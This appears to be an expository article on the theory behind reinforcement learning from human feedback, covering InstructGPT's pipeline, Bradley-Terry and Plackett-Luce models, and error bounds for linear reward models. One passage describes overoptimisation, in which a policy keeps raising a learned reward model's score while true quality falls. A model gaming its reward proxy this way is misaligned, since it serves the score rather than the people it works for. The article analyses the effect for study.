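# Does reward-model theory explain why RLHF works? Guarantees under linear rewards and their limits

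## What is RLHF, and what about its success needs explaining?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, now usually a language model, on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare two or more outputs and mark the ones they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that gives a prompt and response a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Researchers first applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games, and later to summarising text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general instructions with InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from its earlier language model GPT-3.

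Comparisons are attractive partly because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness can rarely be captured by a single correct text.

RLHF succeeded in practice before its theory was developed. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the standard way of fitting a reward model is accurate under certain assumptions, and they presented the proof as support for what InstructGPT had achieved. Whether the proof does support this depends on how the pipeline works in detail and which of its results need explaining.

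### One prompt through the pipeline

A prompt is the text a user gives the model, and a response is the whole text the model returns. A policy is the rule by which a model chooses responses to a prompt; for a language model, it is the probability distribution over responses. In one example from Ouyang and colleagues, the prompt is a question about what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in internet text, answered that the cannonball would bounce off and that a pumpkin is a strong magnet.

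RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors write good answers to thousands of prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used 12,725 training prompts at this stage, most of which the contractors had written. The resulting model serves as the reference policy. Reinforcement learning starts from it, and a penalty keeps the model being trained close to it.

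Next, the fine-tuned model generates several responses to the cannonball prompt, and a contractor ranks them from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues showed each contractor between four and nine responses at a time, so each ranking contained between 6 and 36 pairs. They did this for 33,207 training prompts, about four fifths of them from customers. Most of the ranked responses came from supervised models, and a smaller share came from models already trained with reinforcement learning. Most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor, to save money.

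The developers then fit the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues took a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters and replaced the layer that turns the network's internal state into word predictions with one that outputs a single number. They trained it to give the higher number to the response the contractor preferred. They used this reward model for policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters, because larger reward models were less stable in training and took far more compute to run. One pass over the data was enough, and the model quickly overfitted with more.

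In the last stage the language model writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) raises the probability of the responses that scored well, while limiting how far any single update can move the policy. No human reads these responses during training. InstructGPT went through 256,000 such episodes on about 31,000 prompts. From each score Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another), so that the policy maximised, on average,

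r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model, π the policy in training and π_ref the reference policy. They set β to 0.02. With that value, a response of 100 tokens loses one point of reward if training has made each of its tokens about 1.65 times as likely as before. The main InstructGPT models also received some continued training on ordinary pretraining text, which reduced the losses that RLHF had caused on standard language benchmarks.

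Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Fine-tuning used less than 2% of the computation that pretraining GPT-3 did. But these preference results reflect both the handwritten demonstrations and the reward model. InstructGPT won 73.4 ± 2% of comparisons against a 175-billion-parameter model that had received only supervised fine-tuning, which is the better measure of what the reward model and PPO added.

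When asked about the pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result because too many factors were involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly because they had asked contractors to reward epistemic humility. The contractors may have favoured answers that hedge, and the policy would then have learned this preference from the reward model.

### Where learned reward models remain in use

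Developers no longer rely on learned reward models for every task. Where a program can check an answer, as in mathematics or code, they can instead use a verification function that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports that this had become the de facto method in such domains by 2025. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes another alternative, in which a language model grades each response against a written rubric and a formula combines the grades into one reward.

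Learned reward models are still used to train models for conversation. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a model after pretraining, includes an RLHF stage that needs no new human labels because it uses Skywork-Reward-V2, a publicly available reward model. The developers considered direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They rejected it because they wanted the reward to act on the policy's own responses rather than on a fixed dataset. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) uses the same family of reward models. In its experiments, training on a mixture of mathematics and chat prompts, with one learned reward model scoring both, kept the gains in mathematics and added most of the gains in open-ended conversation.

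The form of the reward model is changing too. *RRC* (2026) compares the InstructGPT type, which outputs a number, with generative reward models, which write out a judgement as text. It trains both on 40,500 labelled preference examples, not far from InstructGPT's number of ranked prompts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a generative reward model that is periodically recalibrated on human labels. The developers consider fresh labels on the trained policy's outputs the only reliable way to detect that the policy has drifted from what people prefer. These individual recipes don't show how common the practice is, but they show that developers still fit rewards to human comparisons, in a narrower role than in 2022.

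### From comparisons to a score

A reward model needs an assumption about how a hidden score produces a visible choice. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, in which the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their rewards. For responses A and B to a prompt x,

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / ( exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)) ) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ),

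where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the two rewards are equal, people choose A half the time. If the answer that the pumpkin bursts has a reward of 1.2 and the hedging answer a reward of 0.2, the gap is 1 and people choose the first with probability 0.73. A gap of 2 gives 0.88. The model thus has room for disagreement, and it treats disagreement as information, since a choice that people make 73% of the time reveals a smaller gap than one they make 95% of the time.

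For each pair, InstructGPT's reward-model loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the contractor's choice. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the contractor chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if not. Minimising the sum of these losses means finding the parameters under which the observed choices are most probable, which statisticians call the maximum likelihood estimator (MLE).

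Theorists usually also simplify the problem by treating a whole response as a single action. A language model writes token by token, which could be described as a long sequence of decisions, each changing the situation for the next. InstructGPT's training environment instead presents a prompt, receives a complete response, returns the reward and ends the episode. This set-up is a contextual bandit, in which the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and nothing that happens on one prompt affects the next. It fits the way the contractors worked, since they ranked finished texts. However, it leaves out conversations in which an early answer shapes what the user asks later, and it does not determine which words in a response earned the score. Zhu and colleagues begin with this case and later extend their results to sequences of decisions.

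Treating every possible text as a separate action creates a difficulty of its own. If each text had an unrelated reward, no feasible number of comparisons could determine them all. Some structure has to connect the reward of a new response to the rewards of responses that people have already judged, and in the 2023 analysis that structure is linearity. A linear reward has the form

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y) = θ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + θ_dφ_d(x, y).

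The feature map φ turns a prompt and response into a vector of d numbers. Zhu and colleagues assume that φ is known and fixed, so only the d weights in θ must be estimated from the comparisons. In a language model, the usual candidate for φ is the last hidden state, the vector that the network computes just before its output layer. According to Liu and colleagues, this vector has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. The weights in the reward model's new final layer then correspond to θ, and fitting them under BTL amounts to a logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors. InstructGPT's developers, however, trained the rest of the network along with the final layer, so φ was not fixed. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this departure from their theory in a footnote.

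Comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. The BTL formula contains only the difference r(x, A) − r(x, B), so adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities. When people compare responses only within a prompt, as InstructGPT's contractors did, adding a different constant for each prompt changes none of them either. A response that scores 2 on the cannonball prompt therefore isn't necessarily better than one that scores 1 on a request for a short story.

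Zhu and colleagues illustrate this limit in the linear case with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their rewards are θ₁ + θ₂ and θ₁, so the difference is θ₂, and people could compare the two responses a million times without providing any information about θ₁. The same holds for any direction in feature space along which the compared responses never differ. If only a constant is missing, it can be set by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero, and Zhu and colleagues require the weights in θ to sum to zero. Such a constant doesn't affect the choice among responses to one prompt, which depends only on differences in reward. But if new responses differ along an unmeasured direction, the comparisons don't determine how that difference should affect their rewards.

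### Three results that call for a theory

Ouyang and colleagues trained a usable 6-billion-parameter reward model on rankings for 33,207 prompts, although the contractors who supplied the rankings often disagreed. These contractors agreed with each other on 72.6 ± 1.5% of comparisons. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training set with 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy, and those of contractors whose labels they had not seen with 69.6 ± 0.9% accuracy.

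The reward model's 72% accuracy should be judged against the limit set by disagreement among people. If each of two contractors independently prefers A with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 72.6% implies that a perfect predictor, which always names the response that more people prefer, would be right between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on whether the disagreement is spread evenly over all pairs or concentrated in some of them. If the two published rates refer to similar pairs, the reward model was nearly as accurate as a perfect predictor at the low end of this range and eleven points less accurate at the high end. In either case, its ability to generalise from noisy judgements to new responses and new judges needs explaining.

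The second result concerns rankings. When a contractor ranks nine responses, the 36 resulting pairs are not independent judgements, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A must also beat C. Ouyang and colleagues applied the BTL loss to every pair. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Keeping the pairs from one prompt together in training removed the overfitting and considerably improved accuracy on held-out data, but the loss still treated each pair as a separate comparison. Statisticians model whole rankings with the Plackett-Luce (PL) model, which extends BTL to K responses. It is not obvious that treating the pairs as separate comparisons should give the right answer.

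Optimising the learned reward helps at first but can later do harm. Contractors preferred the PPO models to the supervised ones, so raising the score did improve responses. But Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward rose during policy training and then fell. When the true reward falls while the reward model's score keeps rising, this is called overoptimisation, and Ouyang and colleagues had added their KL penalty to mitigate it. An adequate theory has to explain both the initial improvement and the later decline.

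Zhu and colleagues make a strong claim in their abstract, that their results "validate the empirical success of existing RLHF algorithms in InstructGPT", and in their introduction they extend it to ChatGPT. They prove that if the true reward is linear and people choose as the BTL or PL model describes, both the MLE and the estimator that splits rankings into pairs approach the true weights as comparisons accumulate, at least in the directions the data cover. They also give a reason for caution about the pipeline by proving that a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward can remain poor however many comparisons there are.

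A guarantee of this kind explains InstructGPT's success only if its conditions held for InstructGPT, at least approximately, and were the reason it worked. Suppose the contractors' preferences were not linear in the features GPT-3 computed before reward training, and the reward model succeeded because training reshaped those features. The theorem would still be true, but it would not explain why the reward model succeeded. An error bound that shrinks with more data shows that some number of comparisons is enough, but not whether OpenAI had that many. The theorem also concerns the weights of a reward model, whereas the contractors voted on the responses of a policy trained on it.

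Zhu and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They describe their work as a first step, and the questions they leave open include the effect of features that change during training, models of human choice other than BTL and PL, and a theory of the whole procedure, in which developers fine-tune an already capable policy instead of picking the top-scoring response.

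## How accurately can a linear reward be learned from human comparisons?

A linear reward turns the fitting of a reward model into a standard statistical problem. Write v for the feature difference φ(x, A) − φ(x, B) between two responses to the same prompt. The gap between their rewards is then θ · v, and the BTL formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(θ · v).

This is logistic regression, which predicts an outcome with two possible values from a list of numbers. Here the numbers are the d entries of v, the outcome is the person's choice, and the coefficients are the reward weights θ. The MLE minimises a loss that is convex in θ, so any local minimum is also a global one, and standard algorithms find it reliably. If φ changes during training, the loss is no longer convex.

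We can solve a case with one feature by hand. Suppose φ equals 1 for a response that commits to an answer and 0 for one that hedges. People compare a committed response with a hedged one 100 times, so v = 1 every time, and they choose the committed response 70 times. The probability of these choices is proportional to σ(θ)^70 · (1 − σ(θ))^30, which is largest when σ(θ) = 0.7. Hence θ̂ = ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85.

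The estimate is more precise when the loss rises more sharply on either side of its minimum. Each comparison adds p(1 − p) to the loss's curvature (its second derivative), where p is the predicted probability of choosing A. The total is 100 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 21, so the standard error is 1/√21 ≈ 0.22. A 95% confidence interval for θ runs from about 0.42 to 1.27, which corresponds to people preferring the committed answer between 60% and 78% of the time. Four times as many comparisons would halve the standard error.

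When people almost always choose the same response, we know which one they prefer, but we can estimate the size of the gap much less precisely. If people had chosen the committed answer 99 times out of 100, the estimate would be ln 99 ≈ 4.6, with a standard error of about 1.0. At 100 out of 100 there is no finite estimate, because a larger θ always makes the observed choices more probable. Zhu and colleagues keep the estimate finite by searching only among weight vectors of length at most B.

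### Measuring the error on the compared pairs

With many features, the data may determine some weights well and others badly. Suppose there are two features, and the responses in half of the comparisons differ only in the first, by 1, while those in the other half differ only in the second, by 0.1. If the estimated weights are off by 0.2 and 2, respectively, the predicted reward gap is off by 0.2 on every pair (0.2 × 1 or 2 × 0.1), even though the second weight's error is ten times as large.

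Zhu and colleagues use a measure of error that takes this into account. They define the data covariance Σ as the average of the outer products v vᵀ over the n compared pairs. In the example it is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.5 and 0.005, which record how much the data vary in each direction. The error of an estimate θ̂ relative to the true weights θ* is then

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ = √( (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ*) ).

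Multiplying this out gives the square root of the average of (θ̂ · v − θ* · v)² over the compared pairs, which is the root-mean-square error of the predicted reward gap on the pairs that people judged. In the example it equals 0.2. It does not bound the error on other pairs. For two new responses that differ by 1 in the second feature, the predicted gap would be off by 2. This matters once a policy chooses responses unlike those in the data.

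The guarantee is Lemma 3.1 of the 2023 paper. It assumes that the true reward is θ* · φ, that people choose independently according to the BTL model, that no feature vector is longer than L, and that θ* is no longer than B. It treats the compared pairs as given, so it needs no assumption about how the developers selected them. Then for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) + λB² ),

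where

γ = 1 / ( 2 + e^(−2LB) + e^(2LB) ).

C is a universal constant that Zhu and colleagues do not calculate. The term λI adds a small amount λ to the covariance in every direction, because Σ has no inverse when some direction never varies in the data. As λ shrinks towards zero, the lemma becomes a bound on the gap error defined above. The log term is needed for the bound to hold with high probability. For 99% confidence it adds 4.6 to d, which is a small increase when d is large.

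Without that term, the error bound is proportional to √(d/n)/γ. Developers need four times as many comparisons to halve the bound, and twice as many to keep it the same if the number of features doubles. γ depends on LB, which caps the absolute value of any reward.

The paper's main text has LB in the exponents of γ, but the proof in its appendix has 2LB. The proof is correct because γ depends on the difference between two rewards. Each reward lies between −LB and LB, so the difference can be as large as 2LB.

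### How the proof works

The argument compares the upward curvature of the loss with how large a slope random choices can give it at the true weights. For convenience, we use the average loss per comparison instead of the sum.

The curvature of the average loss is the average of p(1 − p) v vᵀ. Under the BTL model, p(1 − p) equals 1/(2 + e^(θ·v) + e^(−θ·v)). It is 0.25 when the two responses have equal rewards and falls as the gap grows. Since no gap exceeds 2LB, every comparison contributes at least γ, so the loss curves at least γ times as much as Σ in every direction. Writing e for the error θ̂ − θ* and g for the gradient at θ*, we get

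loss(θ̂) ≥ loss(θ*) + g · e + (γ/2) ‖e‖²_Σ.

Zhu and colleagues leave out the factor of one half, which makes no difference because C can absorb it.

If the frequencies of people's choices exactly matched their probabilities, the gradient at θ* would be zero and the MLE would recover the true gaps. In a finite sample, the gradient g is the average of (p − c) v, where c is 1 if the person chose A and 0 otherwise. The expected value of p − c is zero, so the terms tend to cancel. Zhu and colleagues measure g with the norm ‖g‖_{Σ⁻¹}, which scales it relative to Σ so that directions with large feature differences don't count for more just because their noise is larger. The expected squared norm is at most d/n. They then use a concentration inequality, which limits how likely a sum of random terms is to be far from its mean, to bound the squared norm by a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n with probability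 at least 1 − δ.

The MLE minimises the loss, so loss(θ̂) cannot exceed loss(θ*). The inequality above therefore gives

(γ/2) ‖e‖²_Σ ≤ −g · e ≤ ‖g‖_{Σ⁻¹} ‖e‖_Σ,

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Dividing both sides by ‖e‖_Σ leaves an error of at most 2‖g‖_{Σ⁻¹}/γ, which is of order √(d/n)/γ. The full proof uses Σ + λI where Σ has no inverse. It also covers training that stops slightly short of the minimum, at the cost of an additional term for the remaining loss.

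We can check this reasoning on the case of 70 wins in 100, where the gradient is typically about √(0.21/100) ≈ 0.046 and the curvature is 0.21. Their ratio is 0.22, the same as the standard error found earlier.

The general bound is looser than this calculation because it assumes the worst case for noise and curvature separately, though in practice the two are linked. When a gap is large, p(1 − p) is small, so the loss curves less, but people's choices are also more predictable, which makes the gradient less noisy. In the one-feature case the standard error is 1/√(n·p(1 − p)), so it grows with the square root of 1/(p(1 − p)), while the lemma's bound has 1/γ without the square root.

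### Earlier results and the lower bound

Most of this argument predates RLHF for language models. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) estimates quality scores for d items, such as chess players or search results, from n comparisons. This is the tabular case, where each item has its own weight and one item's score can't be inferred from another's. In this case, φ has a 1 in the item's own position and zeros elsewhere, and Σ is the Laplacian matrix of a graph whose edges join compared items. Zhu and colleagues say their lemma generalises this result to arbitrary feature vectors, and their proof follows the same structure.

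Zhu and colleagues also credit work on dueling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. Faury and colleagues proved a similar bound for logistic bandits in 2020, and Pacchiano, Saha and Lee proved one for reinforcement learning from trajectory preferences in 2021. Zhu and colleagues improve the logarithmic factors for a fixed dataset because they do not have to combine many probability statements into one.

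Shah and colleagues also proved that no choice of loss or algorithm can do much better. When n is large enough, any estimator based on n comparisons has an expected squared error in the Σ norm of at least a constant times d/n for some true scores. The constant depends on the range of the scores. Zhu and colleagues state that a similar argument shows their own bound is optimal. Extra comparisons therefore cannot reduce the worst-case error faster than √(d/n).

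This optimality is in terms of d and n, with the range treated as a constant. As the range grows, the upper bound of Shah and colleagues rises and their lower bound falls. They proved that some limit on the scores is necessary, because the worst-case error becomes infinite if the scores can be arbitrarily large. They link this to the difficulty of estimating probabilities very close to 0 or 1, as with 100 wins out of 100.

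They also found that the error depends on d and n in the same way for comparisons as for numerical ratings, even though a comparison conveys at most one bit and a rating is a real number. Only the constant differs, so comparisons can be the better choice when people's ratings are noisier than their comparisons.

The choice of pairs affects the error in individual scores much more than the error in the gaps on compared pairs. Shah and colleagues bound the error in individual scores by an expression that divides by the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, which is small when only a few comparisons connect one group of items to another. Zhu and colleagues derive a related rule that a developer who can choose the next comparison should pick a pair whose feature difference the earlier data cover worst.

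When people compare whole trajectories, such as conversations of several turns or a robot's movements over time, the BTL model applies to the total reward of each trajectory. Fitting is still logistic regression, but v is now the difference between two sums of features. If each of H steps has a reward between −LB and LB, the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by up to 2HLB, which replaces 2LB in γ. With LB = 1, going from one step to five raises 1/γ from 9.5 to about 22,000. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also fits the reward by logistic regression on whole trajectories, and the leading term of its bound on the resulting policy contains a factor of H². *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a formal separation between learning from numerical rewards and learning from trajectory preferences,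 so results for numerical rewards do not automatically carry over.

### The bound at realistic sizes

To see whether the lemma guarantees useful accuracy for a language model, we can set d to 4,096, the length of the last hidden state in LLaMA 7B, and n to 100,000 independent comparisons. InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings contained at least 199,000 pairs, but pairs from the same ranking are not independent, so 100,000 is a reasonable order of magnitude. The calculation below sets the unknown constant C to 1 and drops the log term. For these values of d and n, √(d/n) is 0.20.

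| LB | Largest possible gap | Largest preference probability | 1/γ | Bound, √(d/n)/γ | Largest possible error | Large-sample error, √(d/(γn)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 1.9 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% | 57 | 11.5 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 99.75% | 405 | 82 | 12 | 4.1 |

The assumptions alone place both the true gap and the estimated gap between −2LB and 2LB, so the error can't exceed 4LB. When LB = 1, the lemma improves on this trivial bound, giving 1.9 instead of 4. When LB = 3, it gives 82, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 12. The lemma's bound stops being informative when LB reaches about 1.7.

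Even 1.9 is a weak guarantee. If LB = 1, a reward model that gave every response the same score would have an error of at most 2, without any data. With an error of 1.9, a model could also predict an 87% preference for one response over another when people are evenly split.

LB = 1 is also unrealistically low, because it means that people never prefer one response to another more than 88% of the time. They surely prefer a sensible answer to gibberish more reliably than that. With LB = 3, reducing the bound to 0.5 would take about 2.7 billion comparisons. This problem would be easy to miss using the exponents in the paper's main text, which have LB in place of 2LB, because the bound at LB = 3 would then be 4.5, well below 12.

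Two features of the proof make the guarantee better than these figures suggest. The first is that d is the number of directions in which the compared responses differ, which may be far below 4,096. If they differed along only 200 directions, the bound at LB = 3 would fall from 82 to 18, which is still above the trivial limit.

The other is the treatment of curvature, which has a larger effect. As n grows with d fixed, standard maximum likelihood theory bounds the expected squared error by d/(γn), with no unknown constant. The last column of the table shows the square root of this bound, which is below the trivial limit in every row. These values are large-sample approximations, not guarantees at a given n, and they still assume that every compared pair could have the largest possible gap.

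For InstructGPT, we can estimate the average curvature from the contractors' agreement rate of 72.6%. If the contractors chose independently, the probability that two of them disagree is 2p(1 − p). This averaged 0.274, so p(1 − p) averaged about 0.137, which is 55 times γ at LB = 3. If one-sided pairs are equally common in all feature directions, the large-sample error with d = 4,096 and n = 100,000 is about √(4,096/(0.137 × 100,000)) ≈ 0.55.

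An error of 0.55 is tolerable. If the true reward gap between two responses is 1, an estimate that is too low by 0.55 would lower the predicted preference from 73% to 61%, but would still rank the responses correctly. So if the reward were linear in 4,096 fixed features, a dataset of about this size would probably be enough to learn it accurately enough to be useful. This conclusion depends on the large-sample approximation and on how often contractors disagreed, and Lemma 3.1 alone does not establish it.

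### Removing the dependence on reward range

Bounds that grow exponentially with R_max, the scale of the reward, appear throughout the theory of RLHF. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) examines them for online learning, where the algorithm generates new responses and obtains new comparisons as it learns. The paper points out that one language-model response often dominates another almost completely, which under the BTL model implies a large R_max and makes the existing bounds useless. It refutes an earlier conjecture that the exponential factor was unavoidable with an algorithm, SE-POPO, which it presents as the first without this factor. It also argues that the factor reflects a real limitation of the earlier algorithms, not just weak analysis.

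The result does not fix the weakness in Lemma 3.1, because an online learner can look for comparisons that the lemma's MLE may not have. These are comparisons between closely matched responses, where p(1 − p) is near its maximum of 0.25 and each choice carries the most information about the gap. The MLE can use only the pairs in the dataset. If people are nearly unanimous on all of them, no analysis can recover the exact sizes of the gaps.

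A reward model can predict people's choices well while misjudging large gaps in reward between responses. If it mistakes a gap of 6 for a gap of 8, the predicted preference changes only from 99.75% to 99.97%. The accuracy figures published for InstructGPT measure only how well the model predicts choices, so they don't show whether its scores are accurate enough for reinforcement learning, which uses the scores directly.

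### Testing the role of curvature

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, tested whether low curvature causes problems in actual training. They studied DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. These methods replace the reward with the log-probability of a response under the policy, usually relative to the reference policy, and their loss depends on the difference in this quantity between the preferred and rejected responses.

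Their theorem has much in common with the lemma. They compare the trained policy π with a benchmark policy π*, the one that fits people's preferences exactly. When the preferences follow the BTL model and the method is DPO, π* is the best policy under a KL penalty. If the loss of π is within ε of the minimum, then the average KL divergence between π* and π is at most

√(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R/2) · (Cε/c).

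Here c is the curvature of the loss, R bounds the size of the gap, and C measures how well the data cover the responses that π* would give. For the logistic loss, c falls exponentially as R grows. Agarwal and colleagues call this scaling "not ideal" but typical, and cite Zhu and colleagues among others whose results have it. A squared loss, which pulls the gap towards a fixed target, has constant curvature, but the theorem still depends on R because the factor e^R appears in the last term for every loss.

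The experiment used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries compared by human judges. A T5 language model with 770 million parameters was fine-tuned on the preferred summaries, then trained on the comparisons for 20,000 steps of 32 examples each, with a weak KL penalty. The training runs used either the logistic loss or the squared loss, each with and without the reference policy in the formula. With the reference policy, the logistic loss gives DPO and the squared loss gives IPO. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a language model from Google, was then used to judge the new summaries against those of the model before preference training.

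The summaries improved quickly at first with either loss. Under the logistic loss, their quality peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, whether or not the formula included the reference policy. Under the squared loss, it peaked after a similar number of steps and stayed near that level. Including the reference policy made the squared-loss summaries consistently better.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the range and the curvature from the last batch of training.

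| Loss | Reference policy in the formula | Range R | Curvature c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | yes (DPO) | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic | no | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
| Squared | yes (IPO) | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Squared | no | 4.9 | 2.0 |

The curvature of the logistic loss was about 3,000 times smaller. The ranges are closer than they look, because each loss first multiplies the gap by a coefficient. The best coefficient for the logistic loss was 0.1, and the reported coefficient for the squared loss was 0.5, so the scaled gaps are about 7.3 and 2.3 respectively. A scaled logistic gap of 7.3 corresponds to a predicted preference of 99.9%, far more certainty than a single human judgement can justify. The logistic loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training on the same pairs can increase the gap indefinitely, just as θ̂ has no finite value after 100 wins out of 100.

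The log-probabilities fit this account. Under the logistic loss, the policy's probabilities fell sharply for both preferred and rejected summaries, but faster for the rejected ones, so the gap between them widened. The decline was much smaller under the squared loss. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the sharp decline caused the collapse in quality.

Their measurements support a link between curvature and performance but don't establish which caused which. They took the measurements at the end of training, long after the logistic policies had collapsed, and the growing gap itself lowers the curvature. They also tested only one small model on one task, and the judge's prompt described it as an expert who prefers "very short and high quality summaries". They did not test a separately fitted reward model. InstructGPT's reward model used the same logistic loss, but its developers stopped after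 one pass over the data, which limited how far the gaps could grow.

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the squared loss kept the reward gaps small and did better than the loss that is statistically correct when people choose as the BTL model describes. However, they acknowledge that the squared loss assumes a less realistic model of human choice than BTL. It corresponds to a preference probability of one half plus half the reward gap, which exceeds 1 whenever the gap does.

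## Why can rankings be split into pairs to train a reward model?

The guarantee for pairs assumes that judgements are independent, but the K(K−1)/2 pairwise judgements from one InstructGPT ranking of K responses are not. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so a contractor who misreads one response can get all eight wrong. Splitting rankings into pairs still leads to the right reward if people rank as the Plackett-Luce (PL) model describes.

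### The Plackett-Luce model

The PL model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The ranking y₁, y₂, …, y_K, from best to worst, therefore has probability

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ y_K) = ∏ₖ exp(r(x, yₖ)) / ( exp(r(x, yₖ)) + exp(r(x, yₖ₊₁)) + … + exp(r(x, y_K)) ),

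where the product runs over k from 1 to K. With K = 2 this is the BTL formula.

Suppose that responses A, B and C have weights exp(r) of 4, 2 and 1. Three of the six possible orders place A before B:

- A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21.
- A, C, B has probability 4/7 × 1/3 = 4/21.
- C, A, B has probability 1/7 × 4/6 = 2/21.

They add up to 14/21, or 2/3. BTL gives the same probability, 4/(4 + 2), to a rater who sees only A and B.

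The match holds for any weights and any K. As long as A and B both remain, the rater is twice as likely to pick A as B, whatever else is on the list. The other responses affect only how soon the rater picks one of the two, and when that happens, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of A.

For each pair, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one, and the true weights θ* give the true probability for every pair. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms depend on each other, so θ* minimises the expected loss over all the pairs. The overlap between pairs makes the estimate noisier but doesn't change what it converges to as rankings accumulate.

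This argument requires developers to keep every pair or choose pairs without looking at the ranking. If they kept only pairs of adjacent responses, A would beat B in 63% of the remaining comparisons between the two, instead of 67%. If they kept only the best and worst response from each ranking, A would beat B in 77% of them. Either rule would bias the estimated gap between A and B.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a study of reward learning for simulated robots, calls pairs split from rankings "rank-broken" data and points out that the splitting discards the joint structure of the ranking. Rank breaking can also work outside the PL model. *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* (2020) uses it to find the best item under a much wider class of choice models, in which the odds between two items may depend on which other items are offered.

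### Two estimators and their guarantees

Zhu and colleagues analyse two ways of fitting a linear reward to n rankings. The full-ranking estimator maximises the PL probability of the rankings as a whole. The split estimator, which InstructGPT used, maximises the product of the BTL probabilities of all the pairs. The data covariance Σ for both estimators averages over every pair in every ranking.

Theorem 4.1 covers the full-ranking estimator. With probability at least 1 − δ,

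‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ C · √( K⁴(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) + λB² ), with γ = e^(−4LB).

Theorem 4.2 gives the same bound for the split estimator, but without the K⁴ factor and with a larger γ, equal to 1/(2 + e^(−2LB) + e^(2LB)). Both theorems assume the PL model, and both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√n once λ is small enough.

Taken literally, these bounds strongly favour splitting. The K⁴ in the full-ranking bound is inside the square root, so it multiplies the bound by 16 for rankings of four and by 81 for rankings of nine. With LB = 1, the smaller γ multiplies it by a further factor of nearly 6. Zhu and colleagues think their analysis of the full-ranking estimator is loose, and add that the dependence on K matters little if K is small. They consider only small K because people struggle to compare many items at once, and cite a recommendation of at most seven, though some of InstructGPT's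 contractors ranked nine.

The factor probably comes from a crude bound on the noise. A ranking contains about K²/2 pairs, and if a proof allows all their errors to point the same way, the bound on the noise grows like K². For the split estimator, the curvature of the loss also grows with the number of pairs, and the two effects cancel. The guaranteed curvature of the full-ranking loss doesn't grow this way.

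Theorem 4.3 shows that the comparison reverses in large samples. Both estimates then follow a normal distribution centred on θ*, and the full-ranking estimator has the smaller variance. Its variance is the inverse of the Fisher information, which measures how much a ranking reveals about θ. This is the smallest variance a well-behaved estimator can have in large samples. The variance of the split estimator is H⁻¹ M H⁻¹, where H is the expected curvature of the pairwise loss and M is the covariance of its gradient. If the pairs were independent under BTL, M would equal H and the variance would be H⁻¹, but the overlap between pairs makes M larger.

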